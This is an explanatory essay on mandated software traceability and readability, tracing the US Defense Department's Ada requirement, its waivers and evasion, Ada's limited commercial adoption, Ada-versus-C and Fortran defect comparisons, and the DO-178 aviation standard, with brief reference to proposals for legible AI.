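# Mandated traceability in safety-critical software, from the Ada mandate to DO-178

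## What it means to trace software, and why a buyer might have to demand it

Software traceability means recording links between what a program must do, its design, its code and its tests, so that a person can follow the links in both directions. It matters most where a software fault can kill people, as in aircraft and weapons. Two official rules were meant to make such software easier for outsiders to follow. From 1983 until 1997, the US Defense Department told its contractors to write military software in Ada, a programming language whose designers made readability a priority. Civil aviation regulators have instead relied since 1982 on DO-178, an industry document whose later editions call for evidence that aircraft code follows from a written requirement and that developers tested every requirement.

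Both rules cost money, and suppliers might have done some of the same work without them. How much the rules added also matters for AI, because lawmakers and researchers now discuss whether to require legible AI, meaning systems built so that people can follow how they reach their outputs.

### One small function, from requirement to test

Many aircraft carry a terrain awareness and warning system, a computer that alerts the crew when they are in danger of flying into the ground. *Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2012), a standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets minimum requirements for this equipment. One requirement is a recorded voice that calls out "Five Hundred" as the aircraft descends through 500 feet above the terrain or the nearest runway. The callout must not play when the aircraft climbs through the same height, for example after an abandoned landing.

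That is a requirement: a statement of what the software must do, with nothing about how. To meet it, a programmer writes source code, which is the program in the form that people write and read. In Ada, the heart of it could look like this:

```
if Previous_Height >= 500 and Current_Height < 500 then
   Play (Five_Hundred);
end if;
```

The program compares each new height reading with the one before it, and plays the recording only if the aircraft has just crossed 500 feet on the way down. A compiler, which is itself a program, translates the source code into object code, the machine instructions that the aircraft's processor runs. A test runs the finished program on chosen inputs and compares its behavior with the requirement. The program should play the recording when a reading of 510 feet is followed by one of 490, and stay silent when the order is reversed.

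Now suppose the developer numbers the requirement R12 and writes that number beside the three lines of code and on the two tests. Anyone can then go from R12 to its code and tests, or from a puzzling line of code back to the requirement it serves. Arkley (2007), in *Benefits of Traceability in Software Development*, dates the term "traceability" to US military projects of the 1950s, where it meant roughly the ability to show that an electro-mechanical system satisfied its requirements. He also cites a standard from the engineering body IEEE that recommends links in both directions and calls the forward ones, from requirement to code, especially important once the software is in service. An engineer who changes the code at that stage has to find every requirement the change might affect.

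The links usually begin at the written requirement, so they leave out the reasons behind it. R12, for example, does not record why someone chose 500 feet rather than 400. *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) drew on studies of more than 100 practitioners and attributed most of the trouble with traceability to the period before the requirement is written down. The rules on military and aircraft software deal mostly with what happens after that point.

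### Readable code and traceable code

Code can be readable without being traceable, as the callout shows. When the aircraft flies level at about 500 feet in rough air, the reading wavers between 495 and 505, and the voice keeps repeating itself. A sensible programmer might add a line that silences the voice, once it has spoken, until the aircraft has climbed past 600 feet. The line is clear, but the FAA's paragraph on callouts has no such rule. If the programmer leaves no record, the next engineer cannot tell whether the line came from a pilot's complaint, a safety study or a whim. The line is also dangerous, because a crew that abandons a landing at 450 feet, levels off at 580 and descends again will not hear the callout on the second approach. Reading the code more carefully might not reveal this danger, since the code does exactly what its author meant. A reviewer who noticed that the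 line could not be traced to any requirement would have a reason to question it.

Conversely, suppose everything in the three lines were renamed, so that the heights became A1 and A2 and the threshold became K7, but the note pointing to R12 and its tests stayed. The links would be complete, and a reader would know at once why the code exists, but would still have to search the rest of the program to see whether it is right.

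Ada's rules mainly concern readability. According to *Design Goals and Sources*, a section of the Ada language manual, the designers favored "program readability over ease of writing". They chose English-like wording over coded abbreviations and made programmers declare each variable and its type in advance, so that a compiler can reject an operation that makes no sense for that type. If a programmer declares heights and speeds as separate types, the compiler will reject a comparison between them. Schorsch's *Increasing the Readability and Comprehensibility of Programs* treats language design as only one influence on how well people understand a program, alongside the programmer's style and the layout of the text. Ada also doesn't require programmers to mark a line with the requirement it implements, such as "R12".

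DO-178 mainly covers the links and leaves the choice of language to the developer. The two properties help each other to some extent, because a reviewer must understand a piece of code to confirm that it does what R12 requires.

### A rule about the language or a rule about the evidence

The Ada mandate was a language requirement, meaning it specified which language programmers had to use. It arose from the Defense Department's rising costs and many incompatible programming languages in the 1970s. The department's *Requirements for High Order Computer Programming Languages* (1978) describes a program, begun in 1975, to establish a single language for the department's embedded computers, which are built into larger equipment such as missiles and radios.

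DO-178 specifies the evidence a developer must produce about its software. The FAA standard for terrain warning equipment requires manufacturers to follow the 1992 edition of DO-178 when developing the software. The amount of evidence required depends on how serious a failure would be. A false terrain warning counts as a major failure, and loss of the warning function counts as a minor one. The manufacturer sends the FAA a plan, a software configuration index and a summary of the work, and keeps the remaining records ready for inspection.

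An inspector can tell in seconds whether a file is in Ada, but that reveals little about the file's quality. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review of the department's policy by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that choosing Ada was not enough to ensure reliable software. Evidence is closer to what the authority cares about, but someone competent has to read it, and producing it can become a ritual. One engineer whom Arkley interviewed described tracing on his project as a "quality, rubber stamping process". A language requirement also ties the buyer to whatever compilers and programmers exist for that language, while an evidence requirement adds labor to every project.

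The Defense Department was also in a different position from the FAA, because it was buying the software and would have to use and maintain it. The FAA buys none of the equipment it approves. It makes its demands for the sake of passengers, who have no contract with the programmer and no way to inspect the software.

### Why suppliers might not offer it unasked

An airline comparing two warning systems can test both in flight and hear each call out "Five Hundred", but the test doesn't show whether the code is clear or whether the developer kept traceability links. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) applies economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument to software. If buyers cannot reliably observe quality before they buy, a seller may earn little by providing more of it, and overall quality can decline.

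The committee thought buyers had some protection. A seller with a reputation to protect will maintain some minimum standard, although heavy reliance on reputation makes it harder for new firms to enter the market. Warranties and evidence that buyers can inspect also help, but buyers do not always use such information well. The committee cites a study in which people choosing a health plan relied more on other patients' ratings than on objective data about care. The Defense Department could in principle go further than most buyers by having its own engineers read the source code before accepting it. But it has historically had few people able to do so, according to the National Research Council committee of 1997.

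Even a buyer who can see the difference must also value a benefit that comes late. Citibank told that committee that 80 percent of its software budget went to sustaining and enhancing existing code. This is one bank's figure from 1996, but it suggests how much spending can come after the first version is finished, when the people who need to understand the code often didn't write it.

The same gap exists inside a supplier. In 2002, Arkley interviewed 19 engineers on nine aerospace projects at the defense company BAE Systems. The people doing the design and coding were best placed to record links accurately, but doing so didn't help them with their own work. They gave it a low priority, and the records became incomplete and out of date. Some projects gave the job to a separate quality team, which relieved the engineers but increased the number of wrong links. Arkley calls this the "Traceability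 Benefit Problem". It helps to explain why firms might neglect tracing if left alone, and it also suggests that a firm that traces only because it must may produce poor records.

The same thesis includes a counterexample. A BAE Systems team that made car sensors built a tracing system that let it reuse software and negotiate with its customer over changes, and the work became more profitable. So some suppliers will trace for their own benefit. The market-failure argument depends on how many do, which is an empirical question.

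A buyer may also have to demand traceability because a supplier can gain from its absence. If nobody else can follow the code, nobody else can bid for the maintenance. The National Research Council committee found that in the years before Ada, many defense systems could be maintained only by their original developer, which added to the expense. The problem continued after the mandate ended. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, examined five weapon programs and found that all five depended on single suppliers for maintenance. In 2024, the Army signed a support contract for the Stryker armored vehicle without competition, at about $534 million over five years. The auditors picked programs with known problems, so the sample doesn't show how common such problems are. The obstacle in these cases was also mainly that the government lacked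 technical data, or the right to use it, for hardware as much as for software, and even fully traceable code is of little use to a maintainer who isn't allowed to open the files.

A buyer can ask for those rights at the outset. Asking for more than a program needs can raise its cost or deter contractors from bidding, according to the GAO, but the buyer has fewer options once production ends. Congress has been trying to settle the matter by statute. Both chambers passed a right-to-repair measure that would have made contractors hand over repair data, but the final defense bill left it out, Fox News reported in *Trump-backed military right-to-repair plan stripped from Congress' final defense bill*. In 2026, a House committee adopted an amendment giving the department broad rights to technical data and software by default, unless the contractor shows that it needs tighter terms, according to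 Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). By late July, the House and Senate versions of the bill each endorsed a right to repair, over the objections of defense companies, according to Robertson's *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (2026).

### How anyone could know what a mandate added

These are reasons a mandate might be needed, but there is little evidence on whether one achieved anything. In 2007 the National Academies described a "pervasive lack of evidence" in software engineering, including on whether development methods work and what certification schemes achieve. Neither the Ada rule nor DO-178 was tested against a control group, so the remaining evidence is what firms did before a rule took effect, what they say they would do without it, and what they did after it ended.

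Practice before a rule gives a baseline for judging its effect. If most avionics firms were already linking code to requirements in 1980, DO-178 deserves little credit for the links they kept in 1995. But changes after a rule may have other causes. After the Ada mandate, the number of languages in new defense software appeared to shrink, as the Defense Department had wanted. Yet by 1994 the department's second most widely used language was C, which had never been on its approved list, and the computer industry was introducing fewer new kinds of machine, each of which would have needed its own language. The National Research Council committee found it difficult to tell how much of the consolidation the mandate had caused. A rule may also just require what the better firms already do. Their practice then looks the same before and after, and any effect is on the firms that lagged behind, about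 which there are usually fewer records.

Asking firms directly what they would drop avoids the problem of changing times, but it relies heavily on their candor and foresight. A company that wants lighter regulation has a motive to call the work useless, and one that sells compliance services has a motive to defend it. People can also mislead without any strategy. The engineers in Arkley's survey complained about their tracing tools, and he suspected that many of the complaints were "no more than excuses" for a task they saw no point in. Their behavior is probably a better guide. Small teams working in one place kept no formal links and relied on conversation, memory and notes in the margins, while every multinational project had a formal process. This suggests that some tracing would survive without a rule on projects too big for people to talk to each other, though the evidence comes from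 a handful of projects at one company.

The most direct evidence of a mandate's effect is what the same firms do after it is lifted. This evidence exists only for Ada, since aviation regulators have never withdrawn DO-178, and it is hard to interpret. The department owned nearly 50 million lines of Ada in its weapon and command systems in the mid-1990s, and someone had to keep maintaining them, so Ada would have stayed in use for years whatever contractors thought of it. Many projects had also been ignoring the rule without asking permission, so lifting it changed nothing for them. Both facts would make the mandate look less important than it was for those who obeyed it. The commercial market could make it look more important, because it was already moving to C++ and Java when the rule ended, and some contractors who left Ada after 1997 might have left even if the rule had stayed.

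## The Defense Department's Ada requirement, 1975 to 1996

The Ada requirement began as an attempt to cut the number of programming languages in military software. In the early 1970s the Army, Navy and Air Force used many languages, some of them unique to one project or contractor. David Fisher, technical adviser to the Defense Department's language program, wrote in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *A Common Programming Language for the Department of Defense* (1976) that there were "at least 450" general-purpose languages and dialects, and that nobody knew whether the true figure was 500 or 1,500. When Hook, Brykczynski and colleagues asked Fisher about this figure while preparing *A Survey of Computer Programming Languages* (1995), he did not recall a systematic count. GAO's *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989) gives a lower figure for 1974: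 over 300 languages or versions of languages.

Even the lower number was expensive. Each language needed its own compiler and trained programmers, so the department kept paying for the same basic tools and seldom got beyond primitive ones. Often only a program's original developers knew its language, so the department depended on them for maintenance. Fisher had examples of these effects but no measurements, and he wrote that their extent was unknown. He knew more about the software itself. A program built into a weapon often ran to 50,000 or 100,000 lines, and each year's revisions could be as large as the original. It often stayed in service for 10 to 15 years, so several generations of programmers would have to read it.

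The department's computer costs rose by 51 percent between 1968 and 1973, while hardware prices were falling steeply. Officials at the time took the increase as a sign that software development was in trouble, and the figure became a standard argument for Ada, though it supports that argument only weakly. It covers the computers that the services had to report under a 1965 law, which generally excluded computers inside weapons. Fisher thought those computers accounted for more than half of the roughly $3 billion in annual software spending. The National Research Council committee also noted that the department may simply have been paying for computers to do more.

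### The working group and the competition

In 1974 each of the three services proposed its own common language. In January 1975 the Pentagon's research director, Malcolm Currie, asked them for a joint program instead, and they formed the High Order Language Working Group. In a high-order language, such as Fortran or Ada, one statement usually becomes several machine instructions. Much weapon software was then in assembly language, where each statement stands for one instruction and the program is tied to one make of processor.

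The group wrote its requirements before looking for a language, in a series of drafts named Strawman (April 1975), Woodenman, Tinman, Ironman and Steelman (June 1978). Wheeler's *Steelman On-Line*, a web edition of Steelman with a history, quotes a reviewer named Arthur Evans, who told the department that Strawman contradicted itself and asked for too much. Evans later learned that the flaws were deliberate, meant to draw corrections from experts who would have ignored a sensible draft. Fisher's own account also describes the first list as intentionally vague and inconsistent. More than 200 people from 85 defense organizations, 26 contractors and 16 universities contributed.

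The drafts favored the reader of a program. One of Fisher's main requirements was that programmers state the type of each piece of data and the range of each number, because they know these when they write the code and maintainers need them later. Wegner, Morris and colleagues (1977), in *Report to the High Order Language Working Group (HOLWG)*, attributed this preference to the cost of running and maintaining this kind of software, which was generally considerably higher than the cost of developing it. The Ada manual later repeated the preference.

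Six contractors and some outside volunteers compared 23 existing languages with the Tinman requirements, mainly to find out whether the Defense Department could use one of them. They found none good enough to adopt. They ruled out the Navy's CMS-2, the Air Force's Jovial, Fortran and Cobol even as starting points for a new language. They recommended a new design based on Pascal, PL/I or ALGOL 68, and thought it feasible with the technology of the day.

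In 1977 the department hired four vendors to produce competing preliminary designs, called Green, Red, Blue and Yellow. It circulated all four for comment, kept two, and in 1979 chose Green, designed by a team under Jean Ichbiah at Cii-Honeywell Bull. Green became Ada, which the department approved as a military standard in 1980 and the American National Standards Institute approved as a standard in 1983.

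Fisher wrote that adopting a common language would not by itself make software cheaper or more reliable, though it might remove barriers to both. He added that the little evidence available pointed to larger gains from better programming methods and tools. He also thought the effort's success would depend on whether developers accepted the language, which would depend largely on the availability of good compilers.

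### What an Ada program has to state

The altitude callout from the previous section shows what the requirements led to. Suppose the code that checks the height belongs to a unit called Callouts. In Ada, its programmer first writes a specification, separate from the working code:

```
package Callouts is
   type Feet  is range 0 .. 60_000;
   type Knots is range 0 .. 1_000;
   procedure Check_Height (Previous, Current : in Feet);
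end Callouts;
```

This tells a reader that heights are whole numbers of feet between 0 and 60,000, that speeds are something different, and that Check_Height needs two heights. The instructions that compare the heights and play the recording go in a second part, the body, which other programmers can use without reading. Now suppose that another programmer, working in a different file, makes two mistakes:

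```
Height : Feet  := 510;
Speed  : Knots := 140;
...
Height := Speed;          -- a speed stored as a height
Check_Height (Height);    -- the second height is missing
```

An Ada compiler rejects both of the last two lines. Feet and Knots are distinct types, although the machine stores both as plain integers. The compiler also consults the specification of Callouts, so it can see that the call is one height short even though the body is elsewhere. Here is the same fragment in the C of the early 1980s:

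```
typedef int feet;
typedef int knots;
feet  height = 510;
knots speed  = 140;
...
height = speed;
check_height(height);
```

A C compiler of the time accepted all of it. In C, `typedef` only gives an existing type a second name, so feet and knots are both still integers and the programmer can mix them. C also had no way then to declare what values a function took, so the compiler could not detect the missing one. The program would run and use whatever was in memory or a processor register as the current height. Separate checking tools could catch some of these errors. The 1989 C standard let programmers declare a function's parameters, but assigning a speed to a height is still legal in C.

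A compiler often cannot know what value a number will have, so Ada checks ranges while the program is running. If a calculation produces an out-of-range height, such as 70,000 feet, the program raises an error, which the programmer can write code to handle. These checks take time, and the requirements made them optional. An Ada programmer can force a speed into a height by writing `Feet (Speed)`. That may be just as wrong as the original mistake, but a reviewer can see that it was deliberate.

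None of this guarantees a clear program. A programmer in a hurry can declare everything as a plain integer and get little benefit from the type rules, and the compiler cannot check whether 500 feet is the right height for the callout.

### Four versions of the rule

The department started requiring approved languages before it had Ada. Directive 5000.29, issued in April 1976, required projects to use an approved high-order language unless they could show that an alternative was more cost-effective. It also made one office responsible for each language. An interim list of approved languages followed that November.

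Richard DeLauer, the undersecretary for research and engineering, made Ada compulsory in a memorandum of June 10, 1983, that told the services to follow an attached draft policy at once. The draft, the Department of Defense's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1983), required Ada for "mission-critical" programs that entered advanced development from January 1, 1984, or full-scale engineering from July 1. Developers had to use compilers that the department's Ada office had tested against the language standard. A service could waive the rule for one system at a time after weighing the cost of adding another language, but had to send its analysis to a central board, which could reverse the waiver within 30 days. The department never issued the policy in final form, so the mandate rested on the memorandum and the draft for nearly four years.

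Two directives replaced it in the spring of 1987. Castor (1987), the director of the Ada office, announced that the deputy secretary had signed the first on March 30. It required Ada for computers built into weapons, effective immediately, and an Ada-based notation for designing their software. The second, Directive 3405.1, *Computer Programming Language Policy* (Department of Defense, 1987), was dated April 2 and applied to all the department's software. Ada was to be the "single, common, computer programming language" for weapons, intelligence systems and the command of forces. Other software, such as payroll and logistics, had to be in Ada unless another approved language would cost less over the system's life.

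The directive listed nine approved alternatives to Ada, including Fortran, Cobol, Pascal, Jovial and two versions of CMS-2, but not C. Older systems could keep their languages through deployment and maintenance, but not through an upgrade that redesigned or added more than a third of the software. Commercial off-the-shelf software needed no waiver as long as the department did not modify or maintain it. The directive ranked ready-made packages and "advanced software technology" above Ada, so the requirement applied mainly to software written specially for the department.

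Anyone who wanted to use a different language for such software needed a waiver, supported by a life-cycle cost analysis and an assessment of the risks to performance and schedule. The directive said that waivers should be "strictly controlled and closely reviewed", but it left the decision to each service. The central board of 1983 no longer existed, and a service had to show headquarters its reasons only when asked.

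Congress put the rule into law in the defense appropriations act for 1991, Public Law 101-511. According to GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991), congressional committees believed that too many systems still used other languages and that this was delaying the savings from Ada. Section 8092, which took effect at the start of June 1991, provided that, "where cost effective, all Department of Defense software shall be written in" Ada, unless an official named by the secretary of defense granted an exemption.

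The position of "where cost effective" caused an argument. It could mean that Ada was compulsory only where somebody had shown it would save money, or that Ada was the default and a project had to justify using anything else. In *Legislative Mandate for Ada*, an online forum post, Sampson (1990) complained that the sentence had two valid interpretations and too many modifiers if Congress meant to allow few exceptions. The Air Force settled on the second, stricter reading. In a memorandum of April 1991, which Kee later posted online from the Ada office, it treated cost-effectiveness as "the exception and not the norm" and asked for a full cost analysis only from projects that wanted a waiver.

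The act changed less than its wording suggests. The Office of the Secretary of Defense told the services that the law reinforced existing policy, and the Army and Air Force added no new requirement. The Navy, which had required Ada only in weapon systems, extended the rule to information systems. The services still disagreed about waivers. One policy required a waiver for any non-Ada code, while another required one only when such code exceeded a set share of the program.

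### Thirty-one waivers

Few projects asked for exemptions from the Ada requirement. Between 1984 and 1987 the Air Force received five requests for major programs and approved all of them. The Army received ten and approved four. The Navy received 43 between 1985 and 1987, and by July 1988 had approved 23 and refused two, with most of the rest still pending. From 1992 until the National Research Council's review in 1996, the three services granted 31 exemptions, 14 each for the Navy and the Air Force and three for the Army.

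Hook and colleagues surveyed the Defense Department's major weapon programs and information systems in 1994 and found that most of the reported code was not in Ada. The reports covered 237.6 million lines. The weapon systems had 148 million lines in general-purpose high-level languages, of which 33 percent were in Ada and 22 percent in C. When assembly language and the remaining code are included, Ada's share of the weapon systems code falls to a little over a quarter. In the information systems, Ada made up 22 percent of the high-level code and Cobol 59 percent.

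Ada's low share does not by itself prove that anyone broke the rule. The survey counted old and new code together, and much of the Jovial, CMS-2 and Fortran was probably old code that projects were allowed to keep. The weapon systems alone also contained 32.5 million lines of C, which is harder to justify because C was not an approved language and the survey left out at least some of the exempt commercial software. Some of the C may have predated the mandate. Even so, the committee reasoned that the services should have been approving many more waivers each year for weapons alone, and concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the process.

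The survey also counted 37 high-level languages in use, which it called considerable progress from 450. The comparison is rough because the survey counted languages and their main versions in a selection of large systems, while the earlier figure was an estimate for the whole department that included dialects.

One reason projects broke the rule, even though most waiver requests succeeded, was that many managers feared that asking would reflect badly on them. Requests went to an assistant secretary of defense or a service's head of acquisition, separately from the other reviews a project had to pass. Managers told the committee that waivers seemed hard to defend, and those in the Army had some reason to think so, since it rejected more requests than it approved in the early years. Using C without asking carried little visible risk, because the department did not know which projects were following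 the rule and so was badly placed to pursue the others. GAO found in 1988 that neither the department nor the services had a complete list of projects that used Ada. Officials had identified 123 the previous autumn, and within a few months GAO and the Air Force had found another 75.

The officials who judged waivers could handle the small number of requests they received, but in the committee's view they also lacked the expertise to assess the technical merits of all the requests that full compliance would have produced. The system therefore kept working partly because evasion kept the number of requests low. The committee believed a similar process could work in an organization whose managers understood software well enough to argue with their developers about it.

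Some early departures from the Ada requirement were unavoidable. The Navy used custom-built computers on its ships and aircraft, and compiler companies had no reason to write compilers they could not sell to anyone else. The Navy had to develop its own, at an expected cost of about $79.7 million. The tools were not ready until late 1988, and until then the Navy did not require managers of software for those computers to request waivers.

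Ada also worked poorly for some of the tasks the department had designed it for. An Army project for helicopters that would detect and jam enemy weapons needed its computers to respond in less than four milliseconds. GAO reported that in the most demanding systems of this kind, early Ada compilers produced programs that were too large and too slow, and the language gave programmers too little control over the order and timing of tasks. The Software Engineering Institute, a research center that the department funded, advised writing small, critical parts in assembly language until the compilers improved. Of the 100 Ada projects GAO examined, 44 used some assembly language. More than four years after DeLauer's memorandum, only 13 of the 100 were complete. Most of those were studies or tools for using Ada, and none was a weapon system.

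Managers who complied could also do harm. Some chose Ada where it cost more because they did not want to ask for a waiver. The committee described a project with three parts: a new flight program, a simulator based on existing C code, and a ground test system that mixed old and new software in several languages. Ada might suit the first part but be a poor choice for the second. The policy encouraged the manager to write everything in Ada or seek a waiver for everything, although the 1987 directive allowed a waiver for a single subsystem. Other projects did not use tools for building windows and menus because the tools did not generate Ada or were not written in it. Those tools arguably counted as the "advanced software technology" that the directive gave preference over Ada. Staff who knew little about software tended to interpret the rule as narrowly as possible.

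The National Research Council also objected that the policy separated the choice of language from other decisions, such as which commercial components to buy and how the parts of a system should fit together. According to the committee, managers of successful Ada projects usually had good reasons for choosing the language. This does not show whether those projects also had fewer defects or lower costs, and GAO found in 1989 that the department had not yet shown any savings.

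### Why Ada did not spread beyond defense

The department had hoped that other industries would adopt Ada. Fisher expected a common language to create a larger market for independently developed tools, which would have let companies spread their costs over many customers. A researcher cited by the National Research Council estimated that Ada accounted for about 2 percent of computer applications in the United States by the mid-1990s, and that 90,000 of 1.92 million programmers were Ada programmers. Ada did find users in commercial aviation, process control and medical instruments, where a failure can also be dangerous.

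Ada was officially introduced in 1980, but compilers fit for serious work took several more years, and the first were "large, slow, unreliable, and expensive". Wheeler recalls that they often cost orders of magnitude more than the alternatives, and that a typical personal computer needed a special memory card just to load one. He partly blames the decision to allow no subsets of the language. The working group wanted every Ada compiler to accept exactly the same programs, so that code could move from one machine to another. A company therefore could not start with a small, cheap compiler that handled only the simpler features. To be sold to defense projects, a compiler also had to pass a set of tests that had grown to more than 3,000 by the late 1980s. C compilers were much easier to write and were expected to sell better, so a new processor usually got a C compiler first and an Ada compiler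 among the last.

The services paid for some compilers themselves. The Army spent more than $30 million on a set of Ada tools, gave up its plans for the battlefield computers that were to use them, and released the tools to the public. The Air Force set out to build a complete programming environment, ran into delays and rising costs, and finished only the compiler, for about $11.8 million. By 1988 the shortage had eased for most machines. But many organizations that had evaluated Ada in the middle of the decade, when the tools were poor, had invested in something else and were unwilling to look at Ada again.

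The department's practices also kept outsiders away from Ada. It aimed the tools it funded at defense organizations and their contractors, and export controls applied to Ada technology for a time. The publicity was strongly military, which may have put off academics. In a 1994 market survey of people who chose programming languages in non-defense industries, nearly all had heard of C and Cobol, while two-thirds had heard of Ada and one-fifth were familiar with its characteristics.

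Few students learned Ada. A 1996 survey of more than 2,300 colleges and universities with computer science programs found 285 that offered any course in it. Of the 53 leading graduate programs in the United States, six offered one, and only one of those six was in the top ten. Until shortly before then, even the military academies had taught programming in other languages. The number of institutions using Ada in introductory courses grew from 57 in 1993 to 147 in 1996, but by then the department was supporting Ada teaching with grants and cheaper compilers. The committee doubted that the growth would last without such support.

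The job market gave students little reason to ask for more instruction in Ada. In the spring of 1996, committee members reviewed the software job ads in one issue each of the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Washington Post*. Ada accounted for fewer than 3 percent of the more than 1,000 mentions of programming languages and tools, while C and C++ each accounted for more than 23 percent. Defense budgets were shrinking, and an engineer who expected a layoff might prefer to have C++ on a résumé. Employers partly offset this incentive by trying hard to keep people who knew how a radar or a missile worked. They told the committee that such knowledge was harder to find than knowledge of a programming language.

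Ada was also awkward to combine with other software. By the 1990s most developers bought their database or window system instead of writing it. They connected to it through an application programming interface, a published list of the operations that the product offers to other programs. Vendors normally wrote this list for C. An Ada version often arrived months or years later and cost more, and someone had to update it whenever the product changed. Developers could write the connection without the vendor's help, but might need detailed knowledge of the product. Early Ada systems made the problem worse because they were designed for machines that ran only Ada code and had no operating system, which was suitable for a missile but inconvenient on an office computer.

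Several of these problems were fading by the time of the committee's review. Ada compilers had become about as good as those for comparable languages, and one of them, GNAT, was free. Ada 95, a revision of the language, made it easier to connect Ada programs to code in C. Although the committee included people from two companies that sold Ada products, it saw virtually no chance that Ada would take a commercial lead outside its niche. The market for Ada compilers and tools was worth about $200 million a year, and the companies in it had been merging. They still depended on the Defense Department, which was planning to cut its annual support for Ada from $10 million to almost nothing by the end of 1997.

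## Whether Ada software had fewer defects and cost less

By 1996 several organizations had compared Ada programs with programs in other languages, and the National Research Council committee collected their figures. Most of the organizations reported the cost per line of source code and the defect density, which is the number of defects found per thousand lines.

Both measures are misleading if one language needs more lines than another for the same job. Suppose a program takes 100 lines in one language and 200 in another, and each version has two defects. The longer version has half the defect density, even though its users encounter just as many faults.

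### One company's records in Ada and C

The most thorough comparison is *Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada* (Zeigler, 1995), which analyzed the records of Verdix, a company that sold Ada compilers, debuggers and other tools. By then Verdix had merged with another toolmaker to form Rational Software, where Zeigler worked. Verdix had started its main product in C in 1983, because no good Ada compiler existed, and began adding Ada in 1986. By October 1994 the product had about 1.5 million lines of C and 1.3 million of Ada, not counting comments and blank lines.

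The C code cost about $10.50 a line and the Ada code about $6.60. Customers found 1,020 defects in the C code (0.68 per thousand lines) and 122 in the Ada code (0.10 per thousand lines).

Better programmers are unlikely to explain the difference, because 60 of the 62 contributors worked in both languages, using the same debugger, tests and design methods. Three-quarters of new hires had already done substantial work in C, and fewer than a quarter had in Ada. Verdix also took more care with its C code, adding more internal checks to catch errors early. Even so, only three of the people who did significant work in both languages had to fix fewer bugs per feature in C.

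To allow for wordiness, the National Research Council compared the number of lines needed for each feature, meaning a recorded addition to what the product could do. It used 109 lines per feature for Ada and 94 for C, which makes Ada 1.16 times as wordy. Dividing the original ratios by that figure gives:

```
Cost:     (10.5 / 6.6)  / (109 / 94)  =  1.59 / 1.16  =  1.37
Defects:  (0.68 / 0.10) / (109 / 94)  =  6.8  / 1.16  =  5.9
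```

A feature in C therefore cost 1.37 times as much as one in Ada and had 5.9 times as many defects.

These ratios are less exact than they look. The 109 and 94 seem to come from adding Zeigler's averages for two kinds of file, specifications and the bodies that hold the working code, but he counted each feature under only one kind. Dividing all the lines by all the features gives about 55 lines per feature in Ada and 57 in C, so Ada needed about as many lines per feature as C. Zeigler's own cost ratio per feature was 1.63.

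His count of features may in turn flatter Ada. An Ada programmer who adds a procedure for others to use normally has to change both the specification and the body. The records contain nearly equal numbers of Ada features in the two kinds of file, while in C more than four-fifths are in bodies. If Verdix logged many Ada additions twice, each one looks cheaper than it was. A count that is deliberately hard on Ada would include only the features logged in bodies:

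| Basis of comparison | C's cost relative to Ada's | C's defects relative to Ada's |
|---|---|---|
| Per line | 1.6 | about 7 |
| Per feature, National Research Council's correction | 1.37 | 5.9 |
| Per feature, all features in Zeigler's records | 1.63 | 7.3 |
| Per feature, features logged in bodies only | 1.02 | 4.5 |

Ada's cost advantage nearly disappears on the last basis, but C still has several times as many defects. The cost figures are also rougher, because Zeigler estimated them from base salaries and doubled the result to cover overheads.

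C and Ada were used for different parts of the product. The oldest and largest parts were in C, and customers had been using much of that code for longer, so they had more time to find its defects. Zeigler compared ten of the most expensive parts in each language and found 0.62 fixes per feature in C and 0.39 in Ada. This gap was narrower than the twofold gap across the whole product, and he concluded that Ada helped less with harder programming. One component, the optimizer, existed in both languages. Customers reported 31 bugs in the C version and 10 in the Ada version, each over four years, but a different team had redesigned the Ada version from scratch.

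Zeigler attributed the difference to Ada making programmers write down more about their code, which helps both the compiler and later readers. Verdix's programmers wrote 483 comment lines per thousand lines of code in Ada specifications, compared with 186 in the equivalent C files. He thought this was because people read the specifications to understand the program, whereas in C they went straight to the working code. His data cannot separate the benefit to readers from the benefit of automatic checking, so Ada might have had fewer defects even if nobody had found it easier to read.

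### Ada and Fortran at NASA

The Software Engineering Laboratory at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center came closer to a controlled experiment. The laboratory, a partnership with the University of Maryland and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation, had been measuring NASA's satellite software since 1976. In the mid-1980s it had two teams build the same simulator of a satellite's onboard computer, one in Fortran and one in Ada. *Software Process Improvement in the NASA Software Engineering Laboratory* (McGarry, Pajerski and colleagues, 1994) concludes from this and other early projects that using Ada for the first time raised costs by 30 percent and that error rates were similar to Fortran's.

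The two teams differed in design method as well as language, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the language. The Ada team found that the simulator's requirements contained design decisions that assumed Fortran. The requirements were then rewritten for object-oriented design, which organizes a program around its data and the operations on that data.

Later figures look much better for Ada. According to the National Research Council, the laboratory's Ada projects averaged 2.1 defects per thousand lines between 1988 and 1994, and its Fortran projects averaged 4.8. But *Impact of Ada in the Flight Dynamics Division* (Bailey, Waligora and Stark, 1993) counted errors per thousand new or modified statements instead, and found 4.0 in recent Ada projects and 4.8 in recent Fortran ones. An Ada statement took up four to six lines on average and a Fortran statement two or three, so counting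 by lines makes Ada look better. This probably explains part of the disagreement.

Earlier projects had 10.5 errors in Ada and 9.8 in Fortran, so errors had fallen greatly in both languages. Bailey and colleagues attributed this to better design methods and code inspections, which the division had introduced for all its projects. The comparison between the languages is also uneven because the Ada projects were simulators of about 60,000 lines for minicomputers, while the Fortran projects were ground systems of about 200,000 lines for mainframes.

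Costs fell in both languages too, mainly because programmers learned to reuse old code. The Ada teams wrote generics, templates that a programmer can adapt to a new satellite by filling in parameters. By 1989 generics could supply nearly 90 percent of a new simulator, and the effort to deliver one statement of Ada later fell from 0.85 hours to 0.42. Fortran teams achieved almost as much reuse at nearly the same time by applying the same object-oriented ideas. However, they had to keep two libraries totaling nearly 400,000 lines, one for satellites that spin and one for those that do not. Average project times fell by about a third in each language.

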